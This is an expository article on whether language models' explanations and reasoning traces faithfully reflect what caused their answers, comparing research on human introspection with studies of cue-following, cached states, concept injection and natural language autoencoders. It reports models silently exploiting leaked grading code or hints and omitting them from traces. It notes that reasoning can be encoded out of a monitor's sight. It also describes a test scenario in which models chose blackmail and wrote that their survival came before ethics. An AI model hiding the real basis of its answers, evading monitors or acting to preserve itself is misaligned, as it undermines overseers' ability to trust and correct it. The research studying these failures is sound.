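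It also seems to have been too strong. A researcher at Anthropic noticed the mistake, and a 2026 replication of Chen and colleagues' test found that ten Claude models and twenty others all still followed cues. Claude Sonnet 4.5 largely ignored users' wrong opinions, but when a black square marked a wrong option, it chose that option 24 percent of the time. Leaked grading code affected it even more. The replication was informal, and an AI research tool ran the experiments a person had designed, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

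Cues were also more effective when they were correct, a case that earlier tests had mostly not examined. All thirty models were less likely to acknowledge a correct cue than an incorrect one, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. The gap arose partly because models sometimes solve a question on a second try without help. It shrank to 19 points when the replication excluded questions that a model had ever answered correctly by itself. Young cites a study of logic puzzles with a larger gap, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful cues but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. One reason could be that a model can find good arguments for a correct answer once a cue has pointed to it, so the trace reads like an ordinary solution and contains no error for a reader to find.

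It is hard to say whether traces have become more informative over time. Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 credited cues 39 percent of the time, and Young found 74.8 percent for the same model, but Young used more explicit cues and a looser standard. The choice of judge also made a large difference in the replication. R1's score was close to the original when Claude 3 Opus judged the traces, and much higher when the newer Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same ones.

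The two judges disagreed, for example, about a question on a mentally competent 87-year-old who refuses insulin. R1 argued in its trace that doctors should respect such a refusal, but it answered that they should ask a court to appoint a guardian, the option marked correct in leaked grading code. Opus 4.8 judged that R1 had attributed its answer to the code in the trace, and Claude 3 Opus judged that it had not.

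The judge could read only summaries of the traces for several of the newest models, including all the GPT and Gemini models in the replication. The GPT-5.6 models often followed wrong cues and rarely mentioned them, but the summaries may have left out mentions that were in the full traces.

Traces can be useful even if they often omit cues. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that people who monitor a model for dangerous behavior need traces that usually show some sign of the behavior, not a complete account of the model's reasoning. By that standard, a trace that mentions a stolen answer key is informative even if it does not show how much the key affected the answer.

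### Words that help and words that only report

Reasoning traces differ from thinking aloud in an important way because developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct final answers, which reinforces whatever wording in the trace helps produce them. In think-aloud studies, experimenters tell people to concentrate on the task and say whatever comes to mind, and don't reward them for saying things that lead to better answers.

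The reasons for trusting thinking aloud are therefore almost the reverse of those for trusting a reasoning trace. Thinking aloud is credible partly because Fox and colleagues found that it doesn't affect performance, so the words seem to be a by-product of thinking that would have happened anyway. If a trace didn't affect a model's answers, that would be a reason to doubt it, because the model would be reaching its answers some other way. A trace that improves the answers is more like the reasons people gave for their moves in the Tower of Hanoi, or like working out a sum on paper. A person who writes down intermediate results doesn't have to remember them, and the writing is part of how she gets the answer.

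Someone working through a problem on paper for herself has no reason to write down why she tried a particular method, and neither does a model rewarded only for its answer. Chen and colleagues found that training that rewarded only the answer at first made traces somewhat more likely to acknowledge cues, but the improvement soon leveled off. When models learned in training to exploit a cue for a higher reward, their traces mentioned it less than 2 percent of the time.

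Rewarding a model for its answer does not require its reasoning trace to be readable. Roger and Greenblatt (2023) showed that a model can encode steps of its reasoning in text that looks ordinary to a human reader. People who think aloud can also be hard to follow, because they speak in fragments and use private shorthand. But they learned their language from talking to other people, and an hour of solving puzzles will not change what their words mean. Training, by contrast, can keep changing how a model uses words as long as the changes lead to more correct answers.

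## What an explanation can draw on about the earlier answer

When a user asks a language model why it gave an answer, the network has already finished computing that answer. Anything true in the explanation must come from what remains of the computation, or from what the model already knows or can work out now. There are five possible sources, and people have a rough equivalent of each. The weights in the fourth row are the strengths of the network's connections, learned in training.

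| Source | What it can supply | Human counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Visible text | The question, the answer and any reasoning trace still in the conversation | Rereading one's notes or watching a recording of oneself |
| Cached internal states | Results the network computed while processing that text | Remembering what one was thinking at the time |
| The same computation, run again | What the model would answer now, perhaps with a detail changed | Imagining the choice again, like the diner who pictures a menu without prices |
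| Facts about itself stored in the weights | Lasting preferences and habits learned in training | Knowing that one has always hated traffic |
| General theories from human writing | The reasons people usually give for such answers | The causal theories that Nisbett and Wilson described |

Suppose a chatbot recommends the mountains and explains, "You mentioned hiking." The explanation could come from rereading the conversation, or from cached states that reflect how the remark raised the score for "mountains." The chatbot might also have worked out what it would recommend without the remark, learned in training that it tends to send hikers to the mountains, or repeated the common belief that hikers like mountains. A reader cannot tell which happened from the explanation alone. Of these sources, only the cached states contain any of the computation behind this particular answer.

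The content of an explanation sometimes reveals its source. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The description included reading the poem aloud several times and adjusting the rhythm until it felt right. The model could not have read the poem aloud, but human poets often describe working this way.

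Comșa and Shanahan also asked an older Gemini model whether its sampling temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote that its replies had been consistent and unsurprising, and correctly concluded that the temperature was low. With the same prompt at a high setting, it gave a garbled answer and denied having a temperature. They count the correct answer as a minimal kind of introspection, because the temperature had affected the text and the text had affected the estimate. They compare this to a person interpreting her own behavior as she interprets other people's. But the correct answer is not evidence of privileged access, because anyone reading the replies could have made the same estimate.

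Even an accurate report about a network's activations can come from visible text. In an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, a model saw sentences labeled according to its own activations and learned to predict the labels of new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers given only the input words could predict such labels as well as the model did. When the researchers based the labels on an arbitrary pattern in the activations, unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than always guessing the more common label.

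### What the cache keeps, layer by layer

At the first layer, the list of numbers for a token contains little more than the token's identity. The middle layers add information that the network works out, such as what a pronoun refers to. At the last layer, the network can turn the list into scores for the next token.

At each layer, the network also computes two shorter lists from the long one, a key and a value, and the software saves both. These keys and values are the cache. When the network later processes another token, each layer compares a third list, the query q, with the keys k that the same layer saved for earlier tokens. The share of attention that earlier token j receives is:

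s(j) = exp(q·k(j)/√d) / Σ exp(q·k(i)/√d)

Here q·k(j) measures how well the query matches the key, d is the length of the lists, and the sum runs over all the tokens available. The same formula turns scores into word probabilities. The layer then adds up the saved values in proportion to these shares, so the tokens that match best contribute most.

Each layer can read only the keys and values that the same layer saved for earlier tokens. Suppose a network has 60 layers, and layer 40 computes something important about an earlier token. The result enters the cache at layer 41, so when the network processes a word of the explanation, only the last 20 layers can retrieve the result and put it into words. The network can return the result to the lower layers only by writing it out as a token, which is then processed from the first layer. This is one reason reasoning traces help models solve problems.

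The network computes each token while processing the one before it, so the states that led to the answer "95" are stored with the tokens before "95." The network computes the states stored with "95" itself only after the answer is in the text.

Much of the computation never enters the cache. The software saves the last keys and values before the last layer has finished, so it does not keep the final scores for the next token. The upper layers usually contain something close to the prediction, and the model might recover a rough version of it when processing a later token. The cache also omits the queries and the attention weights. It may contain a result that depended on the remark about hiking, but no record of that dependence. It cannot contain the random draw, which happens outside the network.

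In *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, Li (2026) tested how cached states contribute to a decision. In one task, the instructions allowed models to cancel an order only if its status was "pending." After the models had processed the text, Li changed the status but replaced only the keys and values for the status itself. The models still mostly acted on the old status because they had already computed a decision and stored it with later tokens, often punctuation marks and line breaks. When Li recomputed everything after the status, the decision changed to match the new status.

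The stored conclusion was more than a copy of the status. Li kept the status the same and changed one word of the rule so that the opposite action was correct. Moving the later cached states from this version into the original transferred the reversed decision almost completely, while moving only the states for the changed word had almost no effect. Inserting a false conclusion into the later states also made models act against the status in the text.

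Li tested the models' decisions and did not ask them to explain themselves, but the results suggest that the cache preserves a model's conclusion better than the reasoning behind it. Nisbett and Wilson similarly distinguished the content of people's thoughts from the process that produces it. When models wrote a reasoning trace first, updating the status alone was enough to change the decision, because the models reread it. A model that reasons carefully about an earlier answer may likewise reread the text and construct a new argument for that answer.

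### Identical text, identical states

The text and the weights together determine the cache. When Li changed a detail in a prompt, the cached states for the tokens before that detail differed by exactly 0.0. If an experimenter types a word into a model's reply, the cache will therefore be the same as if the model had sampled that word, with no record of who wrote it. A company can also delete the cache and later rebuild it from the conversation with only tiny rounding differences.

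If the software has removed something from the text, such as a reasoning trace, the rebuilt states for the answer will differ from the original ones, which depended on the removed text. The model might then assign its own answer a low probability, because the reasoning that made the answer likely is no longer in the text.

A model may still notice that a planted answer was unlikely, because the states just before it contain something close to the model's prediction. Suppose an experimenter plants a word in half of all conversations, choosing it at random from a list of 10,000. If the model gave the word that appears a probability p, the chance that the experimenter planted it is:

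P(planted) = q / (q + p), where q = 1/10,000

The formula gives a 0.03 percent chance that a word was planted if the model gave it a probability of 30 percent, and a 99 percent chance if the model gave it a probability of one in a million. A model that could recover p would therefore usually be right about whether a word was planted. But if it had sampled the one-in-a-million word itself, it would wrongly conclude that the word was planted, and examining the cache further would not correct the mistake.

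### Disowning a planted word

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested whether Claude models refer to their earlier states when they deny having meant a word. He asked a model which word a sentence brought to mind, but filled in the reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread." When he then asked whether the model had meant to say it, the model usually said it was an accident.

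The model could have reached this verdict by rereading the sentence and working out what it would have said. Alternatively, it could have consulted the prediction it had already made. To find out, Lindsey inserted the idea of bread into the model's earlier activations without changing the text. He first recorded the activations just before the model replied to "Tell me about bread," and subtracted the average for other words. The difference, v, represents the concept. He then added it to the activations h before the planted reply:

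h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the insertion. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, inserting the concept before the word appeared made Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticeably less likely to call the word an accident. Inserting it after the planted reply, while the model processed the question about that reply, did not have a similar effect. The timing of the insertion therefore mattered, not just the presence of bread somewhere in the activations.

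The insertion worked best slightly more than halfway up the network. Only the layers from that point upward could have read it, so a model that reread the original words with its lower layers would have missed it. This is good evidence that cached states influenced the model's verdict. However, rereading and remembering are not sharply separate, because a model can draw on its states at any level from the raw words to the finished prediction.

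When the model accepted the planted word, it also made up a reason why the word had come to mind. One reason was so strange that the model withdrew it, but another was plausible and the model stated it confidently. The real reason was that Lindsey had inserted the concept. The model drew on its earlier states when it said it had meant the word, but its explanation did not describe what had caused those states. People who defend a swapped photograph also explain a choice that an experimenter has attributed to them, but in the model's case the experimenter had altered the earlier states it drew on.

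### Injected thoughts and unusual states

In a more direct test, Lindsey told models that he might inject a "thought" into their activations and asked whether they detected one. At the best injection layer and strength, Opus 4.1 reported an injection and correctly named the concept about 20 percent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, the released Claude models never claimed to detect one.

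For example, Lindsey injected the difference between a text in capital letters and an ordinary one. The model began its reply by reporting a thought connected with loudness or shouting, before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept. He also injected concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and the models did not become more likely to say yes. He warns that the rest of such a reply, including any description of how the thought felt, may still be confabulated.

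Macar, Yang and colleagues later repeated the basic finding in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, reporting moderate detection rates and no false alarms across a variety of prompts. They attribute the ability largely to the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

But Singh and colleagues point out that every trial in Lindsey's experiment was either normal or involved an injection, so a model that could detect only that something was unusual would give the same answers as one that could detect interference with its activations. They added a third kind of trial, in which the activations were left unchanged but the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept and wanted to relate everything to it.

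The researchers could not run this test on the Claude models, so they used open ones. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced the original result, detecting some injections with very few false alarms, but they also often reported an injection when only the prompt had changed. This mistake is understandable, because the only other answer available was that nothing had happened. When the researchers added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text, Llama performed near chance and mostly reported an injection, while Qwen tended to report that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B also failed to distinguish the two kinds of interference.

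These failures show that passing the original test is not enough to establish that a model detects interference with its own activations, though Claude might not fail in the same way and models might be able to learn the distinction. A general sense that something is wrong does not easily explain how a model names the injected concept, but injecting the concept can itself make the model more likely to mention the word.

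Singh and colleagues also set a more demanding requirement, which they call second-order computation. A first-order state represents something about the task, such as the answer to a question, while a second-order state represents something about another state, such as that the answer was a guess. A system that does second-order monitoring uses second-order states to keep track of its own processing. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number in the network exceeded a threshold, without representing its own processing. Accurate reports are therefore not enough to establish second-order monitoring. Researchers would also need to find the internal process that produces the reports.

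The experiment with planted words is less open to the objection about unusual states. If inserting a concept had merely led the model to detect that something was wrong, the model should have become more likely to disown the planted word, but it became less likely. Even so, the model could produce this result by simply comparing its earlier prediction with the word that followed, which would use cached states without second-order monitoring.

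A faithful explanation does not strictly require second-order monitoring or running the computation again. If the states that produced an answer reliably led the model to describe them correctly, the explanation would be faithful however the network did it. Singh and colleagues note, as Binder and colleagues had earlier, that a model could predict its own behavior by simulating its answer. A user could learn from such a simulation what the model tends to do and which details matter, but the simulation might differ from the computation that produced the original answer.

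### Which states can become words

A network may keep a state and use it without being able to put it into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a method for finding the states that a model is ready to talk about. It estimates how a small change to an activation at one layer would affect what the model says, either immediately or later in the text. Leaving out a rescaling step, the calculation is:

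scores = U × J × h, where J = average of ∂h(final)/∂h

Here h is the activation, and h(final) is the last layer's output, a list of numbers, at the same token or a later one. J is the average effect of a small change in h on h(final) across 1,000 texts, and U turns h(final) into a score for every word. Averaging shows what the activation generally makes the model more likely to say, not just its role in one sentence.

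When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" scored highly just before the model answered. When they replaced the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby." They then split the network's representations of various concepts into the part their method could express in words and the rest. The expressible part made up only 6 to 7 percent of the variation in a typical representation, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the rest at the same strength.

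Some of this difference is built into the method, which selects activity for its effect on words. But the rest of the representation had no effect on the answers once the researchers stopped it from turning into the expressible kind in later layers. This suggests that a concept has to take the expressible form before the model can report it. The method is approximate and mainly covers concepts that fit in a single token, so it probably misses some reportable states.

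In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage that called for an adjective as its next word. When they asked for the next word, the model correctly supplied an adjective, but the word "adjective" did not appear among the states it was ready to report. The word did appear there when they asked what part of speech would come next. The model used the grammatical information in both cases, so the question determined whether that information took a reportable form.

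In that experiment, the question came before the passage. But when a user asks "Why did you say that?", the model has already stored its states for the earlier text, so the question cannot change them. If the model used an option's position without representing it in a reportable form, it would have to work out the position's influence afresh. Ericsson and Simon thought that people face a similar problem when asked about information they never attended to.

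### Tracing an expert's opinion into the explanation

An explanation could also depend on a cause without naming it. A model that chose an option because an expert favored it might never mention the expert, but the expert's opinion could still affect how the model defended the choice. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) looked for such an influence inside four small open models.

The experiment used 2,116 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard. Each began with a sentence saying that an expert in the field had reviewed the question and chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. In three models, the sentence raised the rate of choosing that option from about 22 percent by 64 to 68 percentage points. In the fourth, Llama-3.2-1B, it raised the rate by 29.7 points.

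The models then explained their choice by completing a sentence that began with "Because." Three of the four models attributed their answer to the expert in at most 1.8 percent of cases, and Qwen3-8B did so in 6.4 percent. Eftekharizadeh checked the automatic count by hand and found eight missed mentions in 8,464 explanations. In seven of those, the explanation reached its 48-token limit just before naming the expert, so longer explanations might have contained more mentions.

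To look for an unspoken influence, Eftekharizadeh kept the answer fixed and compared two versions of the conversation. The expert had favored the option that the model was explaining in one version and a different wrong option in the other. If the explanation drew on the expert's opinion, changing the model's internal traces of that opinion should affect the explanation in a specific way.

One method moved activations from the computation of the answer into the computation of the explanation. This changed the probabilities for the explanation's next word, but activations from the version where the expert named the other option had almost the same effect (0.189 compared with 0.194). The models were reacting to foreign activations either way, so the change doesn't show that the explanation used the activations from the answer. Another method searched for a few components of the network that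 carried the expert's influence, but the ones it found did not stand out clearly enough from randomly chosen ones.

The main method looked for a direction in the activations that represented which option the expert had named. The researcher fitted this direction on some questions and tested it on others. In Llama-3.2-3B it accounted for about 95 percent of the relevant variation, so the information was certainly there. Eftekharizadeh then erased it at the last token before the answer:

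h′ = h − (h·v)v

Here v is the direction, scaled to length 1, and h·v is how far the activation h extends along it. Erasing the direction shifted the probabilities at the start of the explanation by 0.28 percent of the shift from changing the expert's opinion. This effect was tiny, but it was the largest in the study and reliably bigger than the effect of erasing a random direction with similar geometry.

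In a stricter comparison, Eftekharizadeh fitted a second direction by the same procedure but scrambled the labels recording which option the expert had named. This control direction could not represent the expert's choice, yet erasing it reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect. At 70 percent, about 0.20 of the 0.28 would be unrelated to the expert's choice. The rule set before the test required the control to reproduce clearly less than half of the effect, so the result did not meet it.

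The two other models that the expert had strongly influenced also failed the test. Qwen3-1.7B showed no detectable effect, and the effect in Qwen3-8B was about 0.01%. Llama-3.2-1B passed when Eftekharizadeh replaced the trace of one opinion with the trace of the other. However, the real direction changed the activations about three times as much as the scrambled version and twelve times as much as the random one, so its larger effect may have come from the larger change.

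The verdict was "not established," which is weaker than concluding that the expert's opinion had no effect on the explanations. Each edit changed a single direction at a single token, and the sentence about the expert stayed in the conversation, where the model could still use it directly at later tokens. Even the largest effect of an edit was a fraction of one percent of the natural effect, so most of whatever influence the opinion had on the explanation probably took another route. Switching the expert's choice also made the expert disagree with the answer, so the comparison changed two things at once. The study most clearly shows that decoding information about a cause from a network, even with 95 percent accuracy, does not establish that the network uses that information in its explanation.

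### Training a model to describe its states

If models do not normally use such information in their explanations, training might teach them to. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* describes models trained to give explanations, with measurements of a model's internals as the correct answers. One task was to predict how an answer would change if a line such as "Hint: B" were missing, and another was to predict how the output would change if the researchers replaced an activation. The table shows how often each model's prediction about Qwen3-8B was entirely correct.

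| Model making the prediction | Removing the hint | Replacing an activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after training | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, without training | 8.9% | 5.0% |

The untrained model almost always predicted that removing the hint would change nothing. After training, Qwen was much better than Llama at predicting how removing the hint would affect Qwen's answers. This is evidence that a model has an advantage in explaining itself, though Qwen, like the model that Guo and colleagues trained, may have simulated how it would answer without the hint.

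In a third task, models learned to describe what kinds of text activated a given feature in Llama-3.1-8B. Another model scored the descriptions against existing labels. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 on its own features, but the earlier Llama-3-8B did just as well, with 77.0. Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9, which rose to 74.1 when the researchers first trained a component to translate between its activations and those of Llama-3.1-8B.

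The advantage seems to come from having similar activations, not from being the same model. A closely related model might therefore be a good outside observer if researchers gave it access to the original model's activations.

In the tasks that involved activations, the researchers inserted the relevant activation directly into the explaining model's input. In an ordinary conversation, a model would first have to find that activation in its own cache, among the states for every earlier token and layer. The models were trained to interpret activations that someone else had selected, so the training doesn't show whether they could learn to find the relevant one themselves.

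## How anyone can tell whether a self-explanation is true

An explanation can be wrong even when it draws on the right information, and it can be right by luck when it draws on none. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know what actually caused the behavior, which they have established in six main ways.

| Method | What it establishes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing groups | A factor changed how often people in a group gave a certain response | The groups were otherwise alike |
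| Covertly substituting a choice | Any reason the person gives for having chosen the substitute is wrong | The person missed the swap and meant to explain a choice, not just describe the item in view |
| Fitting weights to one person's choices | How strongly each listed attribute predicts that person's choices | The list and the formula are adequate, and the person's tastes stayed the same |
| Rerunning a model on the same item with and without a cue | How far the cue changes the odds of each answer to that item | Adding the cue changed nothing else in the prompt, and there were enough runs |
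| Instilling weights by training | The model has preferences that common sense could not have supplied | The training did not also teach the model a separate description of those preferences |
| Intervening on activations | Changing an internal state changes the output | The edit altered only the intended state and left the network working normally |

Secretly swapping the option a person chose for one they rejected is the clearest test of a single explanation, but it can only show that an explanation is false. If a woman explains why she chose a photograph she had rejected, we cannot infer whether her explanations of her actual choices are true.

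Interventions come closest to showing how an answer came about, but one may have no effect because of how the edit was made. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave models a fictional scenario that can lead them to blackmail someone, and inserted sentences into their reasoning traces to discourage it. Sentences that the researchers wrote or took from other traces had little effect. Sentences expressing similar ideas that the model itself had generated at that point changed its decisions much more. Someone who tested only the first kind might have concluded that the traces had little influence on the decisions.

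### From groups to individuals

Nisbett and Wilson relied mainly on comparisons between groups. The psychologists Smith and Miller replied in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978). Their best-known objection is that an effect found between groups does not show what influenced a particular person, so it cannot show that her self-explanation was wrong.

Learning word pairs such as "ocean-moon" raised the frequency of target words such as "Tide" from 10 to 20 percent. The pairs may have doubled every student's chance of giving a target word, or they may have decided the answer for one student in ten and made no difference to the rest. In the second case, half of the students who gave a target word would have given it anyway. A student in that half who said she chose Tide because it was the best-known detergent could have been right, but there is no way to tell from the experiment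 which students were in that half.

It does show that many of the students were wrong. At least ten of every 100 answers were target words that the students would not have given without the pairs, and almost nobody mentioned the pairs. The objection therefore applies to the claim that any particular student confabulated, but not to the claim that many of them did.

*Self-reports on mental processes*, a satirical reply by Nihm, makes a different criticism of the design. Each person sees only one version of the situation, and the experimenter conceals what varies between versions. When people fail to name this difference, the experimenter concludes that they do not understand their own behavior. A shopper who had chosen from the same table several times, with the stockings rearranged, would have had a better chance of noticing that she kept choosing from the right.

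Smith and Miller also called the 1977 thesis unfalsifiable. The thesis attributes accurate reports to causal theories that happen to fit, so an accurate report counts against it only with further evidence, such as a comparison with matched observers. Smith and Miller reanalyzed the data from Nisbett and Bellows's study of the job applicant and found what they considered clear evidence that people had access to their mental processes. They recommended asking under what conditions people have such access. Morris and colleagues did something close to this when they fitted weights to each person's choices of homes and films.

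Rerunning a model answers the objection more fully, because researchers can compare the model with itself. In one experiment in *Thought Branches*, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 answered each question 100 times without any added opinion and 100 times with a professor's opinion favoring a wrong option. Macar and colleagues kept 40 questions on which the opinion made that option at least 10 percentage points more likely. On those questions, the opinion influenced this model, whether or not it influences others. Researchers can't run the same test on a person, because the person would remember the question.

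However, comparing a hundred runs with the opinion to a hundred without it also shows only an effect across a group. If the model chooses option B in 30 runs without the opinion and 80 with it, the opinion clearly affects how this model answers the question. This doesn't show that the opinion changed the answer in any particular one of the 80 runs, and a user who asks for an explanation has seen only one run.

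### How many cued answers would have occurred anyway

Suppose a model chooses a certain wrong option on 22 percent of questions without a cue, and on 90 percent when an expert's opinion favors it. These figures are close to those in Eftekharizadeh's experiment. If the opinion never turns the model away from the option, then:

Share that would have occurred anyway = P(without cue) / P(with cue) = 0.22/0.90 ≈ 24 percent

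The other 76 percent needed the cue. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) derives this formula from two assumptions. The first, which an experimenter can arrange, is that nothing else that affects the answer varies with the cue. The second is that nobody who would give the answer without the cue gives a different one with it.

The correction changes how many explanations count as unfaithful. The model gives the cued answer to 900 out of 1,000 questions. Suppose its explanations mention the expert in 90 of these cases. A simple count then gives 810 unfaithful explanations. But the model would have given the cued answer to 220 of the questions anyway, so explanations that leave out the expert in those cases omit nothing that made a difference. Only the other 680 answers needed the cue, and between 590 and 680 of their explanations omit a cause, depending on how many of the 90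 mentions occur among them.

The number of unfaithful explanations therefore falls from 810 to between 590 and 680. The rate may not fall, because the total now includes only the answers that needed the cue. It was 90 percent in the simple count and is now between 87 and 100 percent. At 100 percent, the 90 explanations that mention the expert are also wrong if they credit him, because his opinion made no difference in those cases.

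The assumption that the cue never turns a model away from the cued answer can fail. A model might avoid an option it would otherwise have chosen because the cue presents it as a stolen answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) includes separate instructions for cases in which a cue leads a model to disagree with it. In the example, the model does not give the cued answer to 100 questions with the cue present, so the cue could have turned it away from that answer at most 100 times. Between 120 and 220 of the 900 cued answers, or 13 to 24 percent, would then have occurred without the cue. *The Probability of Causation* (2017) points out that data can refute the assumption but usually cannot confirm it. Rerunning each question many times helps because it would reveal any question on which the cue made the cued answer less likely.

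When the software draws each answer at random, "would have occurred anyway" can mean two things. Suppose the option has a 22 percent chance on every question without the cue and a 90 percent chance with it. If we imagine the software reusing the same random number, with the cued option assigned to the lowest numbers, any draw below 0.90 gives that option with the cue, and any draw below 0.22 also gives it without the cue. The share is again 0.22/0.90, or about 24 percent. If we imagine a fresh draw, the two results are independent and the share is 22 percent. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) develops the second approach for processes that remain random even when all their causes are known. The two answers are close here, but they would differ more for a weaker cue.

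Researchers can also try to remove the unaffected answers in advance. *CRoS* (2026) uses only wrong cues and only questions that the model has answered correctly without a cue. The questions are open-ended, so the model is unlikely to reach the suggested answer by guessing. Whether this screening works on multiple-choice questions depends on how the 22 percent is spread across them. If the model always chooses the suggested option on 220 questions and never on the other 780, asking once without the cue identifies all 220. If it has a 22 percent chance of choosing that option on every question, asking once removes some questions at random, and the model would still have given 22 percent of the remaining cued answers if asked again without the cue.

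A model's answer to the same question can change even without a cue. In the 2026 replication of Chen and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.1 correctly answered about 31 percent of the questions it had previously got wrong when it was asked them again without a cue.

The correction matters more when the cue is weaker. Courts have often held an exposure responsible for an illness only if it more than doubled the risk, because it is then more likely than not to have caused a given case. By that standard, the expert's opinion easily counts as the cause of a cued answer, but the word pairs narrowly do not, because they exactly doubled the frequency of the target words.

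### One answer, several true explanations

Even if researchers knew that a cue had made the difference, they could disagree about whether an explanation was true, because an answer has more than one kind of explanation. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, describes a trace that first notes a professor's preference for option B and continues, "After careful analysis of the chemical properties, I also arrive at B." Suppose that the professor's remark raises the model's chance of choosing B from 30 to 80 percent, and that it did make the difference this time. At least four accounts of the answer could be true:

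- A reason: the chemical properties, as the model described them, favor B. This can be the model's reason even if it is a bad one.
- A cause: without the professor's remark, the model would have chosen something else.
- An algorithm: the model recalled some properties, compared the options with them, and stopped looking once B seemed to fit.
- A circuit: particular features and connections in the network carried out those steps.

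The trace accurately states the model's reason but is wrong about causes, because "also" implies that the analysis would have led to B without the professor. Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 was instead wrong about the algorithm, though it correctly named the numbers that determined the answer.

*Thought Branches* provides evidence that a reasoning trace can mislead about the cause of an answer while still describing reasoning that affected it. The researchers took traces that followed a professor's opinion in the prompt without mentioning it, copied their opening sentences into a prompt without the opinion, and let the model continue. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the professor's answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The reasoning therefore carried the opinion's influence. The word "Wait," which often marks a point where a model reconsiders,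 appeared 30 percent less often when the opinion was in the prompt. A truthful explanation might therefore be that the opinion made the model less inclined to question its own argument.

A stated reason can also have almost no effect on a decision. In the blackmail scenario, some models wrote that their own survival came before ethical considerations. Macar and colleagues regenerated the traces without such sentences, repeating this if the idea came back later, and found that the decision to blackmail hardly changed. They suggest that the sentences were rationalizations. But the experiment shows only that stating the reason made little difference. The motive could remain, because a network could still represent its survival without writing about it.

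Each kind of explanation needs its own test. Running the model without the cue tests a claim about what caused its answer, while testing a claim about its algorithm requires changing an intermediate result to see what follows. An explanation can pass one test and fail another. Zaman and Srivastava found that many of the traces a cue test had classed as unfaithful, and for some models more than half, were faithful by other measures. Smith and Miller made a related objection to the 1977 article, arguing that it defined causes in a way that made them impossible for people to observe. A shopper can know her reasons and remember the order in which she looked at the stockings, but she cannot observe a difference between groups of shoppers by introspection.

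### Naming an internal state without explaining it

Intervening on activations takes a lot of work for each prompt, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to read a model's internal states. One is the natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic presented in 2026 as a way of turning Claude's thoughts into text. It consists of two adapted copies of a language model. The first turns an activation into a short English description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards them when the reconstruction is close to the original. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

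FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstruction, and h̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The versions for three Claude models score about 0.6 to 0.8.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good reconstruction score does not show that a description of an activation is true. They imagine a description that lists apologetic words that trigger the activation, such as "sorry," and adds that the model is choosing a gentle way to break bad news. The list alone may be enough to identify the activation. The added claim is about what the activation does, but it improves the score only if its wording brings the reconstruction closer to the original. Replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating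 the reader's social class might barely change the score.

Researchers can test what a model's internal state does by changing it. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and a feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin." When they replaced this feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento." This supports the claim that the model used Texas as a step toward its answer. Šekrst and Geld point out that "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first suggests how the model got from the question to the answer. A reconstructor that recovered only Texas would give both descriptions the same score.

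Some evidence suggests that autoencoders' descriptions capture states that affect a model's output. When Claude was about to end a line of verse with "rabbit," researchers changed the word to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed activations from both versions, and used the difference to alter Claude's activations. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld reply that the new word picked out a different state, and that the researchers learned what the state did by changing it and watching the output, which they could not have learned from the reconstruction score. The autoencoders' developers themselves recommend treating the descriptions as hypotheses to check by other methods.

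A small experiment in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) supports the argument. It used one autoencoder's reconstructor to compare descriptions of activations. The right description beat descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but it beat a version of itself with one false claim only 60.2 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. With 35 such comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, even this small advantage could be chance. The experiment tested only false claims about the text of the conversation, which a reader can check, and not claims about the model's own processing, which are harder to check.

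Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran several tests of the descriptions, including one of whether they reveal that a hint has misled a model. Performance on all the tests improved early in training, but on some it got worse as training continued.

Suppose a chatbot says it recommended the mountains because the user had mentioned hiking. A researcher checks this with an autoencoder, and its description of the chatbot's activations includes "hiking." This confirms that the network represented hiking when it answered, but not that hiking made it more likely to recommend the mountains. The network might have represented hiking just as strongly while recommending the coast. To find out whether hiking mattered, the researcher would have to remove the user's remark or alter the activation, then see whether the recommendation changed.

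### When a model grades the explanation

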